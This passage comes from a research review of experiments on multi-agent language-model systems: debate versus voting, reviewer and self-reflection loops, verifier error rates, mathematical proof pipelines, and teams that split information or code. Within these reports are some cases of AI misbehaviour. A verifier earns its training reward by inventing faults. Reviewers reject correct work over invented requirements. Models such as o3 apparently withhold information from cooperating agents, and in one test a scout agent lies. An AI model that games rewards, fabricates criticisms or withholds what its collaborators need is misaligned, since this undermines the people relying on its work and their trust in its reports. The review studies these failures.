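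A designer can also give copies of one model different personalities or roles instead of mixing models. Ferreira and colleagues found that this usually lowered accuracy. Compared with debates without personas, three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on school mathematics and 7.3 on common sense, while very different personas reduced it somewhat less. The drop was smaller for more capable models, so it may not occur in the strongest ones. Choi and colleagues found one exception, in which a team with roles such as doctor and psychologist scored 84.2% on medical questions after debating and 82.4% with a vote.

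Nearly all of these experiments use short questions with one correct answer, which suits voting. Debate may help more with creative writing, because agents can improve their drafts, while a vote can only select an existing one. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), five different small models scored 85.6 for quality after debating and 79.2 with a vote, though debating made their output slightly less varied.

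The experiments also cover a narrow range of debates. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that researchers had settled by convention on one design, in which every agent reads all the others' full answers and the group then votes, without systematically comparing it with other designs. Using pairs of different models, Chen and colleagues found that a collaborative protocol that rewards agents for adding information, as their theory favours, detected errors better than earlier forms of debate. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), a mixed team of small models trained through practice debates was 5.0 points more accurate after debating than before. This shows that models can learn to use each other's answers, but not that debating is a better use of tokens than drawing more answers and voting.

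## Experiments on reviewers and reflection loops

A reflection loop works on a single draft instead of combining several answers, so it also suits programs, proofs and company reports, which are hard to vote on. The reviewer that accepts or criticises the draft can be a second agent or the agent that wrote it.

### One loop on a coding task

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, describes a successful review of a draft recursive function for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The reviewer, Claude Haiku, tried the function on 35 and 21 and found that it would never finish, because it kept calling itself with 14 and 21. The reviewer pointed to the faulty line and proposed a fix. The revised function correctly returned 7 and passed its tests. In a full loop, the revision would go back to the reviewer, and the loop would stop when the reviewer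 accepted a draft or the rounds ran out.

If the reviewer accepts a wrong draft (a false acceptance), the loop ends with the error uncorrected. If it rejects a correct draft (a false rejection), the writer may spoil working code while looking for a fault that does not exist. The revision may also fail after a justified rejection.

Suppose an agent writes 100 drafts, of which 70 are right, and a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the right ones. The reviewer passes 63 right drafts and 12 wrong ones, so 84% of what passes is right. The other 25 drafts, 18 wrong and 7 right, go back to the agent for revision. If the agent fixes half of the 18 and spoils one of the 7, 15 of the 25 revised drafts are right, and so are 78 of the original 100. More rounds can't fix the 12 wrong drafts that passed, because only rejected drafts are revised.

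Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured similar rates in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, where ten agents checked their own solutions to command-line tasks. The researchers replayed each run up to the first complete solution and graded that solution to see whether the agent's own verdict was correct. The agents caught 61% of the wrong solutions, passed 90% of the right ones and repaired 49% of the errors they had caught. Accuracy rose by an average of 25 points from the first solution to the last.

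Yet only 52% of the solutions that passed were right, probably because most first solutions were wrong. If only 30 of the 100 drafts in the example were right, the same reviewer would pass 27 right drafts and 28 wrong ones. A reviewer's approval is therefore weaker evidence on hard tasks than on easy ones, even if the reviewer is equally good at both.

### A model rereading its own work

Early results on self-review were mixed. Shinn and colleagues (2023) reported large gains on programming problems with Reflexion, whose agent ran tests it had written itself. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed all outside feedback and found that models struggled to correct their reasoning and that their accuracy sometimes fell.

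Reasoning models still have this problem. *SciΠvot* (Sun, Ren et al., 2026) asked five frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, to choose between an AI agent's original plan for a research project and a senior researcher's correction, which counted as the right choice. The models then reconsidered twice without feedback. Their average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 44.0% and then fell to 42.3%.

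The first review corrected 422 wrong answers and spoiled 302 right ones, while the second corrected 264 and spoiled 305. The first produced a net gain only because the models had started with many more wrong answers than right ones. By these counts, they overturned 28% of their wrong answers and 31% of their right ones. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's threshold model, constant rates like these move accuracy towards 47% whether it starts above or below that level, so the same review would make a model that starts at 60% less accurate. Sun and colleagues had selected cases on which models' choices varied, so the low starting accuracy is weak evidence of how models perform on research decisions in general.

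Some answers changed and then changed back. In one case, a small model had scored zero on several groups of coding tasks. Claude Opus first chose the plan to switch to a larger model. On the first review, it questioned the scoring program, which was faulty, and chose the right plan. On the second, it returned to its first plan, relying on a premise that the project's code contradicted. GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy rose from 29.2% to 52.0%, then fell to 42.7%.

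A review can make more answers wrong when most first answers are right. On the materials science questions in *MatSciBench* (2025), self-correction by five models that do not reason at length worsened 342 answers and improved 233. In 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised a nonexistent error. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones.

Models that only give a verdict on their own answers seem to err in the other direction, by approving wrong answers. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which covers questions about medical images, the odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. Asking for a revision may encourage a model to find faults, while asking for a verdict lets it approve what it has written.

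*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to fix an error in their own output but fixed the same error when it came from someone else. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that adding the word "Wait" to the output reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were able to find many of these errors but did not do so unprompted.

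Reasoning models often check their answers while writing them. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check". Such phrases appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A model that has already checked its own answer leaves fewer errors for another review to find.

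### Another model as reviewer

Lu and colleagues also had 37 open models check one another's answers on nine sets of tasks. They measured the "verifier gain", which is the accuracy of the answers the reviewer passed minus the writer's own accuracy. In the worked example, it is 84 − 70 = 14 points. The gain was smallest when a model checked itself and largest when it checked a model from another family. Models that solved the problems better were more likely to pass wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to pass those from other families. This fits the finding that related models share more errors, and it is a good reason to choose a reviewer from a different family.

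Farrag had six current models from six companies review short Python and Java programs, and measured both kinds of error. When the reviewers gave only a verdict, they passed 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. When they also had to explain the verdict and propose a fix, they passed 0.8% and rejected 5.9%.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which Farrag replicated, reported average false-rejection rates of 41.9% when reviewers gave only a verdict and 60.7% when they also gave an explanation and fix. The reviewers rejected code over invented requirements, extreme inputs, nonexistent runtime errors or slow performance. Under the original scoring, Farrag's models had rates of 14.9% and 20.3% in the same two conditions, so much of the improvement came from newer models. The rest came mainly from better labels. Farrag's checks exposed defects in 79 programs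 that an initial audit had passed as correct, so many apparent false rejections were justified.

Even a low rate of false rejections matters when most work is correct. If 10 of 100 programs are buggy, reviewers that explain and fix would reject almost all of the buggy ones and about five correct ones, so about a third of their rejections would be mistaken. After a justified rejection, the proposed fix passed the tests in 93% of reviews. But when the reviewers rejected a program labelled correct, 17.5% of their fixes failed the tests or did not run. This rose to 29% when Farrag excluded programs that later turned out to be defective.

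The 12 reviewers of hardware code in *RTLReviewBench* (2026) showed the same imbalance. They rarely missed a bug, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed no bugs and rejected 13% of the correct modules. A false rejection does the most harm when the writer believes it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) documents agents damaging correct work after someone falsely told them it was faulty.

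Short programs with known bugs are a fairly easy test for reviewers. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked agents to judge finished changes to real software projects, and the agents were right only 53% of the time. Judging such a change may require knowing how the rest of the project uses the changed code, whereas reviewing one function requires tracing a few lines.

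A reviewer can do better by working out the result again than by rereading the draft. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026) describes a worker that wrote an uppercase Z instead of a lowercase one when recovering embossed text from 3D printer instructions. The reviewer redrew the shape from the original instructions, found the error and asked for that one letter to be changed. Checks can also cause damage. In another task, keyboard and reboot tests disturbed a working desktop, which the system then had to restore.

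### Tests from outside

Running a program gives the loop information that a reviewer's opinion does not. Cuadron and Gupta had ten coding agents each work through 280 chains of 20 requests, with each request building on the code left by the previous one. The agents wrote and ran their own tests, and hidden tests then checked the result. On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains. When a message after each failed request told them only that verification had failed, and they got one chance to repair the code, they completed 59%.

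The same agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but the gap between 95% and 51% doesn't by itself show that errors spread. A long chain is hard even if they don't, because 20 independent requests, each with a 95% chance of success, would all succeed only 36% of the time. Better evidence is that a request failed about twice as often when it started from broken code.

The agents repaired only a tenth to a third of their failures when the message did not describe the problem, and a quarter to a half when it included the name of the failing test. With the repairs, the share of chains in which some earlier test broke also rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

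*Feedback Over Form* (2026) found a similar pattern with small code models. They could usually fix an undefined name when the error message gave the line. They did much worse when a test reported only that the program had returned 3 instead of 5.

Test results add little if the reviewer could easily work them out. When Farrag showed reviewers the results of running the examples in the task description, false rejections fell by 1.5 points. With corrected labels, the drop was 0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero. Farrag cites an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which reviewers saw the full official test results. Five of the six reviewers rejected fewer acceptable changes, and two judged every change correctly.

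Test results can also be wrong. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 16.3% for Reflexion's self-written tests on one set of Python problems. Farrag found that the code released with the original review experiment defined human-written tests for one benchmark but never ran them, so 252 buggy programs passed.

The table compares the error rates of the different checks. The tasks differ, so it does not rank them.

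| Check | Task | Wrong work passed | Right work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent checks its own solution (Luo and colleagues) | Command-line tasks | 39% | about 10% |
| Another model, verdict only (Farrag) | Short programs | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| Another model, explanation and fix (Farrag) | Short programs | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| Tests released with HumanEval (Farrag) | Short programs | 7% | not reported |

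### Further rounds and when to stop

Suppose a task description has 400 tokens, a draft 1,000 and a criticism 200. The first draft uses 1,400 tokens, counting both reading and writing. The reviewer then uses 1,600, and the writer uses 2,600 to read all three and write a new draft. One round of review and revision uses 4,200 tokens, enough for three more independent drafts. If both agents reread the whole history, the next round uses 6,600.

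Here too, a fair test compares repair with independent sampling. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that when both methods are allowed the same number of programs, repairing earlier programs often works only modestly better than writing new ones, and sometimes no better.

Later rounds usually add less than the first. On competition mathematics, *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that the first refinement produced most of the improvement. In *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 74%, 74%, 74% and 73% on 100 reasoning questions as the limit on rounds rose. The loop ended early when the model confirmed its answer, which happened on 82% to 88% of the questions. This kept the average to about 2.1 calls per question, but one call would have been just as accurate.

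More rounds of refinement can also worsen a property that nobody checks. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) cites an experiment by Shukla and colleagues in which a model repeatedly refined code. The average number of security vulnerabilities per program rose from 2.1 in the early rounds to 6.2 in rounds eight to ten.

A fixed number of rounds is the simplest stopping rule, but it wastes tokens on easy tasks and may cut off hard ones. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proposes stopping when the meaning barely changes from one draft to the next. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that texts settle quickly when a model repeatedly refines them, which makes this rule feasible for prose. However, a draft can stop changing while it still contains a mistake, so the rule limits token use without showing that the result is right.

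Another rule requires several approvals. Huang and Yang used it in a system for International Mathematical Olympiad problems, described in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025). *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives the settings. Each run returns a proof after the proof passes five checks, gives up after ten failed checks in a row, and lasts at most 30 rounds. The system uses up to 100 parallel runs per problem.

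If the reviewer from the worked example had to approve a draft five times, and its errors were independent, a wrong draft would pass with a probability of 0.4⁵, or 1%, and a right draft with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. Of the 100 drafts, almost none of the 30 wrong ones would pass, but about 29 of the 70 right ones would be sent back. Real checks are less independent, since a reviewer that misses an error once may miss it every time.

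### Several verifiers at once

*Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du, 2025) used verifiers that checked different things instead of repeating the same check. A model wrote 16 answers to each question, and several verifiers approved or rejected every answer. One verifier might check the mathematics step by step, another the logic or the units. The system returned the answer with the most approvals. No agent revised the answers, so a false rejection could not cause an agent to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

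On competition mathematics, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 52.7% with one answer, 59.0% with a majority vote over 16 answers and 66.0% with the verifiers. The verifiers' advantage over the vote was smaller for stronger models, and GPT-4o scored slightly lower with the verifiers (76.3%) than with the vote (77.3%). All of these models date from 2024.

Both methods get 16 answers in this comparison, but the verifiers need many extra calls. When Lifshitz and colleagues counted all calls, voting did better at small budgets. At large budgets, voting levelled off at about 61%, while the verifiers reached 69% with 256 answers.

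In their ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system, using different verifiers instead of asking the best one repeatedly added an average of 1.2 points on general knowledge questions and 1.5 on graduate-level science. The science results ranged from a gain of eight points to a loss of six, on only 100 questions.

They also tested verifiers built on the same model as the writer. Gemini 1.5 Flash then scored 59.0% on the mathematics problems, the same as with voting. Across the two models and four sets of tasks tested this way, self-verification averaged only 0.4 points more than voting. Much of Gemini's seven-point gain therefore seems to have come from verifiers built on GPT-4o-mini, which was better at mathematics.

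### Generator-verifier systems in mathematics

Loops of drafting and review have had their clearest successes with mathematical proofs. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system with a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all built on a Gemini model. The verifier reads proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. It sends a correct proof to the output and one that needs minor fixes to the reviser (Google DeepMind, 2026). The loop ends when the verifier approves a proof or the attempts run out. If they run out, Aletheia can report that it found no solution.

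Feng and colleagues separated the verifier from the generator because the model found flaws in a finished proof that it had missed while writing. They suggest that a long line of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is. The verifier therefore benefits from reading less than the generator wrote, even though both use the same model.

On 30 Olympiad-level problems, Aletheia scored 93% without tools. That was higher than the score of Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning system on the same base model, at every amount of computation tested. This is the best evidence that the loop itself helps. Feng and colleagues also gave Deep Think the 13 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that Aletheia had answered correctly. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice as much computation as Aletheia. This comparison favours Aletheia, because the researchers chose the problems from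 its successes and did not look for problems that only Deep Think could solve.

The 13 came from a much larger trial, in which Aletheia attempted 700 Erdős problems listed as open and returned 212 candidate solutions. Experts could grade 200 of them and found fundamental flaws in 137 (68.5%), although the verifier had passed all 137. Another 50 were valid but addressed an interpretation of the problem that Erdős had not intended.

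A useful verifier can produce such a poor list when few of the drafts it checks are right. If only 10 of 100 drafts were right, the reviewer in the worked example would pass 9 of them along with 36 wrong ones, so 80% of what it passed would be wrong. Aletheia's list still saved the experts from reading almost 500 other attempts.

A later version of Aletheia did better on FirstProof, a set of ten problems from mathematicians' own research. In each of two runs, it returned proofs for the same six problems and none for the other four. Most experts judged nine of the 12 proofs correct, including at least one for each of the six problems.

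In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained a verifier specifically for proofs. They found that a generator asked to assess its own proof tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They rewarded the verifier for matching experts' scores, but it could earn that reward while inventing the faults it reported. So they added a "meta-verifier", which checks whether the reported faults exist. This raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without lowering the accuracy of its scores. They then trained the generator to judge its own proofs by the same standard.

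For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks before the first revision. It continues for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks. With this search, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human scored 90. Requiring 64 approvals works only if false rejections are very rare. If errors are independent, a false rejection rate of 1.1% per check would reject about half of all correct proofs.

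Newer systems divide the checking further. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors in a proof and another validates them. In Danus, several agents share a growing graph of facts, and a verifier reviews each fact before the others build on it. These checks still depend on a language model's judgment. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a checking agent failed in three runs to validate a correct proof by Aletheia, apparently because the proof relied on a convention that experts leave unstated.

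A formal proof checker such as Lean avoids this dependence. It accepts a proof written in its formal language only if every step follows from the rules, so a wrong proof of the formal statement cannot pass, however persuasive it sounds. But the statement has to be expressible in that language, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that this excludes some research mathematics.

The formal statement can also differ from the intended question. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the problem was vague as listed when an AI system found a proof in Lean, so people had to decide which version Erdős had meant. A formal checker would have caught Aletheia's 137 flawed proofs but accepted the 50 valid answers to the wrong question.

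## Experiments that split information or work between agents

A reviewer can usually read the whole draft it is checking, but when a team divides a task, often no agent sees all the facts or all the work. The agents can then contradict each other even if each does its own part well. These contradictions have three main causes. An agent may never pass on a fact that the others need, such as the sale of the division in the company report. It may work from an old version of something that another agent has since changed. Or the agents may have conflicting instructions, such as when two managers want the same report to cover different accounting years. These problems need different remedies, since sharing more facts doesn't settle which manager's instruction counts.

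### Facts that only one agent has

Communication could raise accuracy when evidence is split between agents. The hidden-profile test, known from research on human groups, checks whether it does. In this test, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, while the private facts together favour the right one. Suppose five agents choose between two job candidates, Adams and Baker, and every fact counts equally. All five know four facts in favour of Adams. Six other facts favour Baker, but each agent knows only two of them. Without discussion, all five would therefore vote for Adams by four facts to two, although the complete evidence favours Baker by six to four.

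Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave Llama 3.1-8B 200 problems of this kind. Each had four shared criteria, six private ones and four candidates, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| System | Right answers | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One call with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Vote of five calls, split evidence | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote of 30 calls, split evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |
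| Debate among five agents, split evidence | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| The same debate with irrelevant messages | 24.8% | 34,819 |

The model solves these problems easily in a single call when it has all the evidence. When the evidence was split, the larger vote did worse than the smaller one because each partial view favoured the wrong candidate. Debate did much better than the larger vote at almost the same cost. But debate did even better when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced every message with an answer to a different problem, so its advantage over voting doesn't prove that the agents used each other's facts.

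The irrelevant messages could not have supplied the missing facts, and 24.8% is about what guessing would give. They apparently broke up the agreement on the wrong candidate. In exploratory logs, an agent whose four peers all named the wrong candidate abandoned it 4% of the time in the real debate and 63% of the time with irrelevant messages. The agents also left out much of what they knew. Only 6% of the problems had every agent mention all of its private criteria.

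A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model did no better. It solved all 50 problems when it had the full evidence, but none when the evidence was split between agents. Of the text it wrote, 94% was private reasoning that the other agents could not read.

These are small models, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar test with much stronger ones. Groups of four Claude agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two investments or two job applicants, and then voted. Each model went through 400 discussions. A majority voted for the better option in about 85% of discussions with Claude Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

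If four agents voted by tossing coins, the better option would get at least three votes 31% of the time. Most of the models therefore did about as well as random voting or worse, even after discussion. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did much better, so the setup does not make failure inevitable, but they still performed well below a single agent with all the information in its context.

Anthropic argues that telling agents to take a lone dissenter more seriously would improve their results on hidden profiles but make them easier to mislead with false reports. It supports this with a test in which an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar from contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

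### Combining data from many agents

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks with exact answers, so the agents don't have to weigh evidence as they do in a hidden profile. In the simplest, each agent holds part of a list of numbers and all of them must report the largest number in the whole list. Harder tasks require each agent to build on its neighbour's result, as in a running total. The hardest, such as sorting the whole list, may require every agent to exchange data with every other.

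The experiment covered 30 tasks, six team sizes from 2 to 100 agents, three ways to communicate and three open models, for a total of 1,620 runs. On average, 36.9% of agents submitted the right answer with DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with 16.9% with GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% with a Qwen3 model. With DeepSeek, the share on the simplest tasks fell from 85% in teams of two to 41% in teams of 100. On the hardest tasks, it fell from 36% in teams of two to zero in teams of 50 and 100.

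The researchers also gave all the data to a single agent. The table shows success rates in percent for GPT-OSS-120B, with the single agent first and the team second.

| Team size | Simple pooling | Neighbour to neighbour | All to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7 / 82.0 | 90.0 / 62.0 | 80.0 / 41.0 |
| 10 | 76.7 / 51.3 | 73.3 / 22.0 | 60.0 / 9.0 |
| 50 | 33.3 / 18.0 | 30.0 / 6.0 | 26.7 / 0.0 |
| 100 | 20.0 / 10.0 | 13.3 / 5.0 | 10.0 / 0.0 |

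The single agent did better at every team size, even when it failed four times out of five. The amount of data grows with the team, which makes the single agent's task harder. Dividing the work should therefore have helped, because each team member still has only a small share to read. The size of the teams' loss is less certain, because Liu and colleagues elsewhere give an average of 34% for this model in teams of two, whereas the table implies about 62%.

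They also classified what went wrong in about 300 runs, half of which succeeded. In 37% of the runs, agents submitted an answer before they had heard from enough of the others. One agent in a team of 100 answered after contacting 28 and gave 208 instead of 114. In 30%, the agents submitted different answers, and in one case a team of 100 produced 12 different values for the same checksum. In 29%, an agent that had received all the data miscalculated, for example giving 619 instead of 620. A run could fall into more than one of these groups.

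Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well enough but fail to combine what they have learned. The calculation errors support this directly. Their other main evidence is that on the simplest tasks, 88% of DeepSeek's answers were close to the truth but only 62% were exactly right. However, an agent missing one number out of a hundred could also come close, and the most common failure, submitting too early, means that an agent had not gathered what it needed. The records therefore suggest that agents sometimes stop too soon and sometimes miscalculate when they have all the information they need.

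How agents communicated made a modest difference. DeepSeek did best when every message went to the whole team (40%) and worst with shared files (32%), while GPT-OSS did best with messages to individual agents (20%) and worst with messages to everyone (14%). A shared store, which designers often recommend for close collaboration, was not best for any of the three models.

In some runs, the other agents all sent their data to one agent, the collector, without being told to. This worked well for finding a maximum but hurt performance on the hardest tasks, where the collector had too much to process. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents should agree on checkpoints before they submit, as the agents in successful runs did, but did not test this remedy.

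### Agreeing on what a message means

Facts can also get lost between agents that do try to share them. In *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), two agents had to find a path through a six-by-six maze. Each agent received a map with about half the cells hidden, but together the two maps showed the whole maze. The agents could write whatever they liked to each other, but had to agree on every move.

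As a control, a single agent received both half-maps, so it had to combine the same split information without talking to another agent. About a third of the 32 models did clearly worse with two half-maps than with one complete map, and nearly all did worse when two copies of the model each held one half-map. Most of the models could solve these mazes alone, so for many of them the main difficulty was the conversation.

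One conversation between two Grok 3 agents failed because one agent gave positions as row and column and the other read them as column and row. The cell the first agent called (1,2) was therefore (2,1) on the second agent's map, where there was a wall. The start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are written the same way in both systems, so nothing at the outset revealed the misunderstanding.

Which agent speaks first matters a good deal. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 together when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. As the opener, o3 defined the coordinates, stated the starting position and asked for the missing cells, but when it went second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style.

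Davidson and colleagues turned this into a remedy they call relay inference, in which a strong model writes the opening message and a weaker model then takes over. One message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weak models, although o3 had seen only half the map and could not have given away the solution. Bringing o3 into a conversation between weak models later helped less, and the benefit shrank the longer they had already talked. The remedy requires little use of the strong model, but the models tested date from 2025, and agreeing on coordinates is simpler than agreeing on, say, what counts as the cost of selling a division.

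### Agents that do not send what they have

When information is split between agents, they need to answer each other's requests as well as understand them. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game in which an agent loses nothing by answering. Ten copies of a model hold 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces. A public directory lists who holds which piece, agents can send as many messages as they like, and a sender keeps its own copy of what it sends. Every agent is told to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue, but it earns revenue only from the tasks it submits itself, so it gains nothing personally by helping.

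The best strategy is to ask for every missing piece, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task once it is complete. Asking and receiving take one round and submitting takes another, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in a 20-round game. A simple program that followed this strategy finished 204.

To learn why models fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the software sent all the requests and the agents only had to answer them. In another, the software answered every request truthfully, and the agents had to ask and submit. The table gives the tasks completed for six of the eight models, as a percentage of the program's total.

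| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was bad at asking for it and at submitting. OpenAI's o3 had the opposite problem. It completed 95% of the possible tasks when requests were answered automatically, so it understood the game, but when o3 only had to answer requests, the group completed 15%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 and two other models withheld information. Based on the private notes that agents wrote before acting, they attribute the weak performers' failures to explicit strategic choices, but acknowledge that such notes may rationalise choices made in some other way.

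A settled tendency to withhold information does not explain o3-mini's results well, because it answered 95% of the requests it received in the ordinary game. Yet its output fell by two thirds when the requests were automated. The software asked every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, and the agents may have handled so many requests badly or stopped treating them as worth answering. The evidence that o3 withholds information is stronger, because it did badly in both versions and answered only 60% of ordinary requests. But in the ordinary game it also submitted fewer than half of the tasks it could have completed, which withholding cannot explain.

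Across the eight models, general ability had no clear relation to results (a correlation of 0.16), although the paper's title suggests that more capable models cooperate less. A stronger model can still cooperate less well than a weaker one, as o3 did compared with o3-mini, but eight models are too few to show much about the general trend.

Different remedies helped different models. Spelling out the strategy ("request what you need; send when asked; submit immediately") roughly doubled the output of the models that were bad at asking and submitting. A 10% bonus for sharing improved the models that had failed to send. Hiding the agents' relative progress from one another had mixed effects, perhaps because it removed both a reason to compete and useful information about the group's progress. A designer therefore has to find out why a team is failing before choosing a fix, and automating each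 side in turn is a practical way to do that.

### Work that changes while others use it

Agents that share facts successfully can still fail when those facts keep changing. Anthropic found in two experiments that the effect of these changes depends on how much the agents rely on each other's work.

In one experiment, agents searched for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. In the coordinated version, 45 agents used a shared forum, chose where to look and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. In the independent version, each agent searched an assigned part of the code. With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about 100,000 per flaw), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about 310,000 per flaw).

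However, the comparison overstates the group's advantage, because about half of its findings lay outside the core code to which the independent agents were confined. The group used roughly 200,000 tokens per flaw in the core code, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on that measure. Much of the apparent saving therefore came from the group's freedom to search where flaws were easier to find. An experiment with 45 independent agents that could search anywhere would show how much the forum contributed. The group's agents did build their own tools and specialise in particular kinds of flaw, which might help in longer searches.

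The group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, but the group had also found 12 of those 21, so the independent agents added only nine. Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary because they had only 12 findings in common, though that is more than half of what the independent agents found.

In a search, an agent that misses a flaw does not damage other agents' work. In the other experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game together, where one agent's code depended on another's. The agents proposed changes to the shared code, which took effect only once someone merged them. All the games were bad, but the groups worked in different ways. A group of 80 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 proposals and a group of 80 Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both groups merged few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned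 them.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while working on shared files. Anthropic also tried assigning the agents to specialised teams and, separately, appointing one agent as chief executive. Neither made much difference, which counts against the idea that roles alone make a team productive. Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. When 30 agents started an early version of the task at the same moment, 18 gave their separate lines of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

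No single agent built the game for comparison, but *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does include a single-agent baseline. It has 652 tasks based on 12 real software projects, and each task consists of two new features that touch the same code. In one example, the first feature makes images editable as the program saves them, and the second adds backups to the same saving process. Two agents each build one feature in a separate copy of the project, and can message each other at any time. Software then merges the two copies and runs the tests for both features. The researchers wrote a joint solution to each task that passes all the tests, so the two features are always compatible.

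Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents that split two features between them succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, around half the success rate of a single agent that built both. Across the five models tested, pairs did about 30% worse on average. Raising the limit of 100 actions per agent did not help, so the pairs were not failing for lack of actions. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Nearly all attempts succeed on the easiest tasks and fail on the hardest, so coordination can make less difference there.

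On a set of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is natural if each extra agent adds a feature that must also work. If each feature succeeded independently about 83% of the time, the rate implied by the two-agent results, all three would succeed 57% of the time and all four 47%. The actual rates are lower, so coordination seems to get harder as the group grows.

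A later version of the study, which Khatua and colleagues presented in October 2026, adds a comparison with people. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten, so dividing the work doesn't make the tasks unreasonably hard. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time.

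The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication. This significantly reduced the number of merge conflicts (incompatible changes to the same lines) with four of the five models, but it did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents could agree on where each would edit without agreeing on what the code should do. In one failed task, two agents carefully divided the lines between them but never discussed the values that their code would have to share.

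Pairs of agents that exchanged a plan in the first message had merge conflicts in 29% of cases, compared with 52% for other pairs, and the difference held at nearly every level of difficulty. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file names. These are correlations, so they don't prove that making agents plan early would reduce conflicts.

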